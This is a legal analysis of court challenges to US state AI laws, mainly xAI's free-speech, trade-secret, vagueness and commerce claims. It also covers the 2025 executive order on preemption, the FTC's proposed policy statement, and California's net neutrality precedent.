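Minnesota's 2023 law against election deepfakes has so far survived a court challenge. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sharer knows or reasonably should know it is fake and meets a further condition (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Eighth Circuit refused an injunction in February 2026 because one of the challengers, state representative Mary Franson, had waited 16 months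 to ask for one (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). Minnesota's brief against xAI cites another 2026 decision, *Maixner v. Eidsness*, in which the same court reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely First Amendment violation. Even a strong speech claim may therefore not win quick relief in that circuit.

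Musk's social media company X Corp. also sued over the election law. It argued that the law violated its editorial discretion, according to *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. It also argued that Section 230 overrode the law. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing to bring the Section 230 claim before the state had enforced the law, FindLaw reported. The free-speech claim survived but is on hold. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Fortune he was "almost positive" that a court would strike the law down. He reasoned that the First Amendment has no exception for political lies and that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid criminal penalties.

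Section 230 is less useful to AI developers than to platforms because it does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content. When Grok writes an answer, xAI looks more like a co-author than a host. The free-speech theory makes this problem worse, since claiming a model's output as the developer's own expression makes it harder to say that someone else provided it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit cited *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, and that Section 230 therefore did not protect it from a suit over a child's death. xAI did not raise Section 230 in its Minnesota case.

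### A pathogen rule and a discrimination rule

Suppose one state requires AI models to refuse detailed help with making a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, and another requires them to avoid "discriminatory" answers. Both rules depend on what an output contains, so a court that considers outputs to be speech might apply strict scrutiny to both, though the pathogen rule would have a much better chance of surviving it.

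Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, and punishing the user after an outbreak is a poor alternative. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a similar restriction, a federal ban on giving expert advice and training to designated terrorist groups, even though the ban depended on what the speaker said. The pathogen rule also doesn't restrict opinions. A model that refuses to give a laboratory protocol can still produce arguments for or against government funding of research on dangerous viruses. States could also argue that a protocol is closer to a tool than to an idea. Minnesota's brief cites a 2026 Third Circuit decision that computer code for 3D-printed guns was not expressive.

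Legislators could still draft the pathogen rule badly. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student does. An AI developer normally has no such intent, and most people who ask about viruses are students, doctors or researchers. A ban on "dangerous biology" would block ordinary textbook material. A rule limited to named pathogens and detailed steps, excluding information already public, would be much easier to defend. Given *Smith*, a duty to take reasonable precautions would also be much easier to defend than a fine for every prohibited answer the model gives.

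A deeper problem with the discrimination rule is that officials would have to decide which answers are discriminatory when users ask, for example, whether affirmative action is fair or why men and women choose different careers. Officials would often be taking one side of a political dispute. The state also has the less restrictive option of enforcing existing law against the employer or lender who discriminates.

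Colorado's original law, SB 24-205, was easier to defend than this hypothetical rule because it concerned decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still regulate conduct rather than speech. That reasoning applies to a tool that ranks résumés, but it applies less well to Grok, because retraining Grok to rank applicants fairly could also change its answers to political questions.

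### Which safety duties are exposed

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 affect model design mainly by requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and they do not regulate what models may say. xAI's theory therefore gives a challenger little to use against that requirement. The theory would matter more against stricter laws, such as the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025. Before the amendment replaced it, that version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The table gives estimates of how exposed different duties would be to this kind of challenge.

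| Duty on the developer | Does it depend on what the outputs contain? | Exposure to a free-speech claim |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | No | Very low |
| Keep the ability to shut a model down | No | Very low |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Only in choosing what to test | Low |
| Stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks | Mostly no; the concern is what the commands do | Low |
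| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Partly | Moderate, because the ban also blocks harmless outputs |
| Make a model refuse detailed help with weapons | Yes | Moderate; a narrow rule would probably survive |
| Keep a model from manipulating or misleading users | Yes | High, because persuasion and fiction are usually protected |
| Make a model's answers fair or politically balanced | Yes, and often on their viewpoint | Highest |

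The ban on release is the hardest of these rules to classify as a limit on speech or on conduct. If a state blocks a model because it could help someone build a weapon, the developer can argue that the state is suppressing millions of lawful answers to prevent a few dangerous ones. That argument is weaker if the danger comes from what the model does on its own. If a model breaks into a power company's network, the commands it sends are much closer to conduct than to speech, because they don't give information to a reader.

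## Trade secrets, vague wording and interstate commerce

xAI has not relied on free speech alone. It also argues that AB 2013, California's training-data law, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow. In Colorado it called SB 24-205 vague and accused the state of regulating business outside its borders. Tobacco companies once defeated a state disclosure law with a trade-secret claim. The interstate-commerce claim, by contrast, became much harder to win after a 2023 Supreme Court decision about pork.

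### When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. A federal law let the agency publish some of the data and use it when judging competitors' applications. The Court reasoned that a trade secret's value comes from keeping the information from others, so publication destroys the property even though the owner still has the information.

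Monsanto won only in part. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as secret, and the Court held that breaking this guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data it submitted before or after those years. After 1978 it also knew the agency might disclose its data, and it chose to sell pesticides on those terms. A state can therefore sometimes make disclosure a condition of selling a product, especially if it announces the condition in advance.

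The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, limited that power in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each cigarette brand in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. The court ruled for the companies. It applied the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. Publishing the lists would have made it much easier for rivals to copy recipes that the companies had long guarded, and Massachusetts had little evidence that it would help smokers. According to the lead opinion, a state that destroys valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect."

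### Why xAI's trade-secret claim was too thin

xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. A developer might train a legal model on an obscure collection of court documents, for example, and a rival that learned of the source could acquire the same documents. To show that it guards such information, xAI described its confidentiality agreements, secure storage and time-limited access.

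xAI's more ambitious argument is that AB 2013 is a per se taking, an outright appropriation that requires compensation however good the state's reasons. Its fallback argument is that the law is a taking under the *Penn Central* test. xAI began developing models in spring 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and says it expected its trade secrets to be legally protected.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, Hattingh (2026) knew of no company that had won a per se claim over trade secrets. Hattingh also doubted that a high-level summary would reveal much. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering rule. As for expectations of secrecy, Hattingh noted that California already requires disclosures about products such as cookware and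 pesticides, and that there is no tradition of secrecy around summaries of AI training data.

xAI may face a further problem under *Monsanto*. The company released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after California's governor had signed AB 2013, so it knew the law's terms when it put those models on the market. Its claim is stronger for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before the signing.

Judge Jesus Bernal did not need to settle these points in March 2026, because xAI had not identified its secrets. He accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. But according to PPC Land, the complaint acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that xAI's datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

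xAI could repair this gap by describing particular datasets to the court under seal. It would still have to explain why a summary would expose them when OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general ones. If California accepts those summaries, Sokhansanj expects xAI to bear the burden of showing that its own would be different.

Even if xAI proves a taking, that might not be enough to block the law. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally should not stop a taking if the owner can sue for compensation. xAI responds that AB 2013 provides no way to get compensation.

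### How redaction answers the claim

California's SB 53 avoids most of this dispute by letting developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. Massachusetts gave the tobacco companies no comparable way to withhold an ingredient. California also leaves trade secrets out of its own public reports. Developers must describe what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. For example, a developer could publish how often its safeguards blocked requests for help with a weapon, but redact the filter's technical details.

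Hattingh thinks New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 are safer from takings claims for this reason, and because the public's interest in preventing mass death is more obvious than its interest in dataset summaries. The drawback is that a developer may redact too much, and outsiders will struggle to tell. If the attorney general challenged a redaction, the developer could revive its takings claim, but the case would concern one passage instead of the whole law.

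### Reasonable care and high-level summaries

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this test less strictly to economic regulation than to criminal laws and laws that affect speech because, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), businesses can study a law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means.

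According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI listed "reasonable care" among the vague terms in Colorado's first AI law. That is a poor example, since courts have applied the same standard in negligence cases for well over a century, and the law presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it met the law's other duties. "Historical discrimination" is a better example because the law didn't specify a period or name any groups, so the exemption that used the phrase depended on an official's view of history.

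xAI also objected that the legislature had left the attorney general to decide what the terms meant. But rules can cure vagueness if the state issues them before it enforces the law, as Colorado plans to do for the replacement, SB 26-189. A vagueness challenge to that law would probably concentrate on phrases such as "materially influence."

AB 2013 is harder to defend against the charge of vagueness. xAI said it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages, or whether a "dataset" was a single download or everything public on the internet. The act also refers in one place to data used to train a model and in another to data used to develop it, and the development data could be a much larger collection.

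Bernal was not persuaded, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He also saw nothing vague in a list of required topics that allows for others. He thought a court might eventually have to decide whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from someone else, but xAI had not said that it operates any.

xAI's vagueness claim also weakens its takings claim. If nobody knows how much detail AB 2013 requires, xAI cannot easily prove that it requires trade secrets. The company has tried to argue both by saying that uncertainty will push developers to disclose too much. Its own limited disclosure, which it says contains no trade secrets, suggests otherwise.

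### Whether "catastrophic risk" is clear enough

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is more precise in some respects. It sets numerical thresholds for casualties and property damage and lists the kinds of incident that count. But the meanings of "foreseeable," "material" and "materially contribute" are uncertain. If a test found that a model raised a novice's chance of completing one step in making a pathogen from 10 to 15 percent, two competent developers could disagree about whether that was a material contribution to a possible attack.

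A challenger could cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury." Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. Predicting how strangers might misuse a model involves some of the same guesswork.

But *Johnson* concerned a law that lengthened prison sentences, and the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that require judging the risk posed by someone's actual conduct. SB 53 imposes civil penalties, and its risk standards apply to a real model that the developer knows better than anyone. The developer sets its own thresholds in its safety framework, where it can decide what a 15 percent result means. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made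 in good faith. A court might still find the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" too vague in one incident-reporting rule, and the legislature could then replace it with a list of behaviors to report.

### Three limits on regulating interstate business

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred that this also limits what states can do, even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) divide the doctrine into rules against discrimination, excessive burdens and extraterritorial regulation. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

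Courts nearly always strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce by favoring the state's own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. AI laws seldom do this, as *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) concedes. xAI noted in its complaint that no major AI developer has its headquarters in Colorado (PPC Land, *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, 2026). That does not prove discrimination, because in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) the Supreme Court let Maryland bar oil refiners from running gas stations, although every refiner affected came from another state.

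The rule on excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. Complying would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The Court struck down the order and said a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

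Extraterritorial regulation means controlling business that takes place wholly in other states. Connecticut once required brewers to promise that their prices in the state were no higher than in neighboring states, so a brewer could not lower its price in Massachusetts without considering Connecticut law. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989).

### What the pork case changed

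In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowed the rules against state laws that burden interstate commerce or have effects outside the state. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farms elsewhere. The producers argued that one state was setting rules for a national industry.

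All nine justices rejected the idea that a law with large effects in other states is nearly always invalid. They read *Healy* and similar cases as being about states that protected their own consumers or businesses at others' expense. The idea still carries some weight in lower courts, especially for price controls. In 2025, as Perault and Ramaswamy point out, the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales outside the state.

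The justices divided over *Pike*. Four thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had, but said judges could not weigh the producers' costs against California's moral interest in how farmers treat pigs. Those five votes ended the case, though the other four justices would have let it continue and cited an estimated 9.2 percent rise in production costs. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test in some form, so a developer can still use it.

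### One state's rule and one national model

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers have fewer ways than pork producers to limit a state law's effects to that state. A farm can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere. A developer usually trains one model for every state, and New York's rules apply if someone else offers that model there. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot stop people in New York from using them. If the product is free, the developer also has no price it can raise to cover the cost of complying.

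xAI made a similar argument against Colorado. Suppose a Colorado resident visits a clinic in another state, and the clinic uses Grok to help make a decision about the patient's care. SB 24-205 could have applied even though xAI built the model in California and the clinic used it outside Colorado. According to Barnes & Thornburg, xAI said that it might have to retrain its models for the whole country.

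In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), Bullock, also of the Institute for Law & AI, considers the commerce argument meritless against the main frontier safety laws. Bullock notes that the Court in *Pike* contrasted Arizona's packing rule with safety laws, an area where it had long accepted local regulation. Andreessen Horowitz argues that these laws would do little for safety, but Bullock considers that a policy judgment for legislators. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that platforms can now adapt their products to each state's law, which weakens the claim that one state's rule will inevitably apply everywhere.

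The essay's point is more convincing for rules about a model's answers than for rules about its training. A company can show users in Minnesota a different warning or block a feature for them, but it cannot cheaply train fifty versions of a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have mostly avoided requiring separate versions by asking for documents, reports and audits instead. A developer can publish one framework nationwide without changing the model.

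When Perault and Ramaswamy wrote about the RAISE Act, their argument relied heavily on the burden for startups and on the act's limits on releasing models. New York has since amended the act to remove those limits and confine the heaviest duties to large developers. Some critics of state AI laws have looked for another constitutional argument. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* acknowledges that *Ross* narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause and proposes a separate doctrine against state laws that obstruct the union.

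### The cost of two different safety rules

A court applying *Pike* would look for the costs that each new law adds. A developer that already tests its models for California cannot count those tests as a cost of a New York law that requires the same ones. The table shows how the burden might grow as two states' rules diverge. Its last three rows are hypothetical.

| Difference between two states | Can one model meet both rules? | Extra cost | Strength of a *Pike* claim |
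|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Yes | Faster investigation and a second filing | Very weak |
| A yearly audit in Illinois, none in California | Yes | The auditor's fee and staff time | Weak |
| Different safety tests before release | Yes, if the developer runs both sets | More testing; perhaps a later release everywhere | Weak to moderate |
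| One state requires changes to training | Usually | Retraining, and a changed product for users in other states | Moderate |
| One state requires an answer that another forbids | No | Separate versions, or leaving one state | Strongest |

The last row resembles *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck had to change its mudguards when driving between the two states, and the evidence showed no safety advantage in Illinois's design. None of the three frontier safety laws puts a developer in that position today. *Ross* also described *Bibb* and similar cases as concerned with transportation between states, so a court might not extend *Bibb* to software.

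The burden on developers can be small. If the Illinois audit cost $2 million a year, a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.4 percent of its revenue on it, and a larger developer would spend a smaller share. The pork producers lost their case despite an estimated cost increase of 9.2 percent. A long delay before each release could cost a developer far more than the audit fee, but the developer would have to show that the audit caused the delay. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, concludes that the state measures that became law largely mirror what developers already do, which makes large extra costs harder to prove.

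The benefits are even harder to measure. Suppose a law cost developers a total of $50 million a year and its only purpose was to prevent a $1 billion disaster. It would have to reduce the annual chance of that disaster by five percentage points to pay for itself. For a $100 billion disaster, 0.05 percentage points would be enough. A judge has no reliable way to estimate either reduction, and some of the benefit would fall outside the state.

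Ramaswamy and Perault accept that judges rarely have the data that *Pike* requires. They propose that legislatures estimate a law's costs and benefits before passing it, that government offices review the results, and that companies report their compliance costs anonymously. Such data could help either side, but until it exists, uncertainty favors the states, because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive.

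### Which claim threatens frontier safety laws most

None of these three claims threatens the frontier safety laws as much as the free-speech objection to publishing risk assessments. The commerce claim is the most dangerous of the three, even though it would probably fail against the current laws. If a developer won on it, the state would lose its power to impose a safety duty on a national model, and the legislature could not easily fix that by rewording the law. The claim will also grow stronger if more states pass differing rules, especially on how developers train their models. Legislators can limit the risk by copying existing definitions and accepting the same reports and audits that other states accept.

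Vagueness comes second because SB 53 and the laws modeled on it use several terms that require judgment. A developer might win a case over an unusual incident, especially if the state had issued no guidance. But a court could block one phrase and leave the rest of the law in force, and the legislature could then define it more precisely.

The trade-secret claim is the least threatening of the three as long as developers can redact what they publish, but it would be the most serious against a law that required full publication of training methods or security measures. A state that wants more detail than redacted documents provide could require developers to share that detail confidentially with regulators or auditors. Developers would then find it much harder to argue that the state had taken their trade secrets, because the information would remain secret.

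## Preemption by the president and federal agencies, and the net neutrality precedent

Preemption needs a federal law that Congress has not passed, unlike free-speech and commerce claims, which rest on the Constitution alone. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to act without waiting for Congress. A year later, the Justice Department has backed xAI in two states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a policy, but most of the order's other steps are late or have not begun.

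Federal officials similarly tried to preempt state net neutrality laws in 2018. The courts rejected their main legal theory, but California's law went unenforced for more than two years.

### What the president ordered

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) assigns work to four agencies and asks the rest to review their grants. On June 22, 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

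| Step | Due | Legal power behind it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | The attorney general's general power to litigate for the United States | Created January 9; joined xAI's Colorado case in April |
| Commerce Department: a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | A statute on the functions of the department's telecommunications agency | Unpublished on June 22; no later publication known |
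| Commerce Department: a funding condition for broadband grants | March 11, 2026 | The 2021 infrastructure law | Postponed in March; no decision by June 30 |
| All agencies: possible conditions on other grants | No deadline | Whatever each grant statute allows | No general condition known |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): a proceeding on a national AI disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | The order names none | Not begun on June 22, for lack of a list |
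| FTC: a policy statement on AI and deception | March 11, 2026 | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Proposed July 1; no final version known |

The Commerce list would have no legal force, since it would only be the department's opinion. But the broadband condition and the FCC proceeding depend on it, so its delay has held up both. The task force can sue without it.

The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and state purchasing apply only to the bill that White House staff were to draft for Congress, so the task force can still challenge a child-safety law.

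A leaked draft of the order attacked California's SB 53 as a burdensome disclosure regime, but the final version dropped that paragraph, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found the two versions otherwise very similar in substance. SB 53 is still at risk because the final order requires Commerce to list laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the FCC to consider a federal standard that would displace conflicting state ones. Both instructions fit the three frontier safety laws better than they fit Colorado's law, the only one the order singles out.

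### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

The Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but it does not mention presidential orders. An executive order instructs federal officials, and it can bind other people only through a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills by executive order during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power.

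*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer to the AI dispute because it involved a state. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals, as an international court had required. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that the memorandum could not override the state's limits on repeated challenges to a conviction.

Trump's order does not purport to void any state law, and it directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law." If California sued a developer under SB 53, the developer could not use the order as a defense. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for headlines saying that Trump had blocked state AI laws.

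### What the task force can do in court

The Justice Department could already sue states without the order, as it had over Arizona's immigration law. The order added a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It suggested arguing that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt them. Neither argument looks promising against a frontier safety law, because the pork case weakened the first and there are few federal regulations on AI models to support the second. LawAI pointed out that the task force may also use any other legal argument.

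In Colorado and Minnesota, xAI went to court first and the department followed. WLF noted that the department would have a harder time in a case it brought alone. One reason is that the free-speech rights at stake belong to developers, and the government cannot always sue to protect other people's constitutional rights. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), the Third Circuit refused to let the department sue the city over police abuses because no statute authorized the suit. The Civil Rights Act allowed the department to join the Colorado case only because xAI had already made an equal-protection claim.

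There is no developer lawsuit over SB 53 for the task force to join, so it would have to file its own against California, probably on the two grounds the order suggests.

The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026, but that one coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Broadband money as leverage

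The order's main financial threat is the loss of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to connect rural and other underserved areas. About $21 billion remains after the states' approved construction plans are funded. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to BEAD money for purposes other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

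The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance five days before the deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On June 30, NTIA head Arielle Roth told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). By then NTIA had approved the construction plans of every state except California and Illinois, two of the three states with frontier safety laws. Roth denied singling out California.

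In September NTIA set aside part of the remaining money for homes and businesses that still lacked service and postponed decisions on other uses. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) gives a timetable for this extra round that adds up to as much as 277 days, or until June 2027, and quotes an estimate that the round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave only about $12 billion to $15 billion that an AI condition could affect.

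Representative Doris Matsui of California told Roth that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI." Courts take such objections seriously. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold highway money from states that allowed drinking before age 21, but said funding conditions must be unambiguous and related to the program's purpose. Conditions must also have a basis in what Congress enacted. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the president could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities, because Congress had not authorized him to.

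NTIA has some discretion over the leftover money, and the order requires it to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects. That explanation is evidently meant to establish the connection *Dole* requires. NTIA would struggle to make a convincing case against the frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework has almost nothing to do with laying cable in rural California.

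The threat has had some effect even though NTIA has not carried it out. Virginia lawmakers held back on AI bills in 2026 partly because of it, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). White House staff also called legislators in Republican states about bills they disliked, which Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described as a "whack-a-mole approach." Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, and suggested that federal pressure may be one cause. Legislative calendars could also account for up to four of the ten missing states, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

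For other discretionary grants, agencies are to consider whether they can require a state with an AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. A state that accepted would be in much the same position as Colorado after its deal with xAI, but no one would have had to sue.

### The FTC proposal and Colorado's repealed law

On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers. The FTC's proposal discusses two Colorado laws, although Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that it centered on regulations the state had already repealed. The proposal describes the repealed SB 24-205, but its example of a law that could lead a company to steer its outputs is the "recently revised" act, SB 26-189, according to the excerpt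 in the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that users expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly trains the system toward another goal, such as correcting historical injustices. Ordinary errors do not count as deception because the company did not intend them. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses might count. Complying with state law would not excuse the company, because a state law that requires it to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 (quoted in Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*)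 and would therefore be preempted.

That last proposition is sound, but it applies to few state laws. Colorado no longer imposes a duty to prevent discrimination, so the FTC's remaining complaint is that developers may be liable when customers use their tools in a discriminatory way, which could lead developers to adjust the tools' outputs. But the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by prominently disclosing its aims. A developer could adjust its tool for Colorado, tell its customers so, and comply with both laws.

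Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) describes a fallback argument the FTC could make, that Colorado's law obstructs Section 5 by pressing developers to make changes that are difficult to describe fully. But Section 5 has coexisted for decades with state consumer protection and civil rights laws, and many of those laws influence what companies tell their customers.

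The document's form is another weakness, because a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding kind of guidance. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. The FTC may have done so because of *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). In that case, the Food and Drug Administration had asserted, in the introduction to a rule on drug labels, that federal standards preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court declined to defer to that assertion, partly because the agency had given the states no chance to comment on it.

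The comments were hostile, with objections from rights groups and some businesses. The ACLU (2026) called the proposal a "thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. It also denied that the FTC could preempt laws Congress had left alone. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, said its members already test and correct their systems for bias, for example so that facial recognition works equally well on Black and white faces.

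The proposal also fits badly with the argument xAI made against Colorado. If a developer's training choices are protected expression, the FTC would struggle to punish a developer for building its own views into a model. The agency would have to show that it was punishing only misleading claims to customers.

### Which companies wanted federal action

OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted relief from state AI laws before Trump signed the order. In March 2025, in comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI complained of overly burdensome state laws and Google asked for a national approach to frontier models instead of a patchwork. Those were general requests for preemption, and it is not publicly known which companies, if any, asked for the task force, the list or the funding conditions.

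The closest match is with Andreessen Horowitz, whose staff argued in 2025 that some state AI laws may violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the first ground the order suggests for lawsuits. The overlap does not prove that the firm asked for the task force, since the argument was widely available. But investors did have a sympathetic listener in David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the president's special advisor for AI and crypto. The order has agencies consult that advisor at almost every step.

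Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* reported that the tech industry welcomed the president's attempt at preemption. WLF noted that Anthropic later took a different position on a bill in Congress, arguing that preemption should be "construed narrowly."

### How California's net neutrality law came to sit idle

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular sites or charging them for faster delivery. The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate "telecommunications services" closely, much as it once regulated telephone companies, but gives it far less power over "information services." In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted net neutrality rules. In December 2017, under a new chairman, it reclassified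 broadband as an information service, repealed most of the rules and barred the states from replacing them.

California replaced the federal net neutrality rules anyway with SB 822, which Governor Jerry Brown signed on September 30, 2018. The Justice Department sued the same day, and trade associations for cable, telephone and wireless companies sued that week. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2019, but in October California agreed not to enforce it until the courts had finished with *Mozilla v. FCC*. In that case, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and a group of states including California were challenging the FCC's order.

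Like Weiser in Colorado, California's attorney general gave up enforcement without a ruling on the law. California had a stronger legal reason, because the *Mozilla* case would decide whether the FCC's ban on state rules was valid.

The D.C. Circuit decided *Mozilla* on October 1, 2019. It let the FCC repeal its own rules but struck down the ban on state ones. The majority wrote that where the FCC "lacks the authority to regulate, it equally lacks the power to preempt." The FCC had given up the authority that might have supported a ban when it reclassified broadband. Judge Stephen Williams dissented, arguing that the states could now defeat the federal policy of deregulation. The majority left open the possibility that a court would find that a particular state law conflicted with the FCC's order.

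California did not benefit from the ruling right away, because its agreement lasted until the time for appeals ran out. The lawsuits over SB 822 resumed in August 2020. The Justice Department dropped its suit in February 2021, shortly after President Biden took office, and later that month Judge John Mendez denied the trade associations an injunction. California could begin enforcing the law on March 25, 2021, nearly 27 months after the planned start and almost 18 months after the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's ban.

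### No power to preempt without power to regulate

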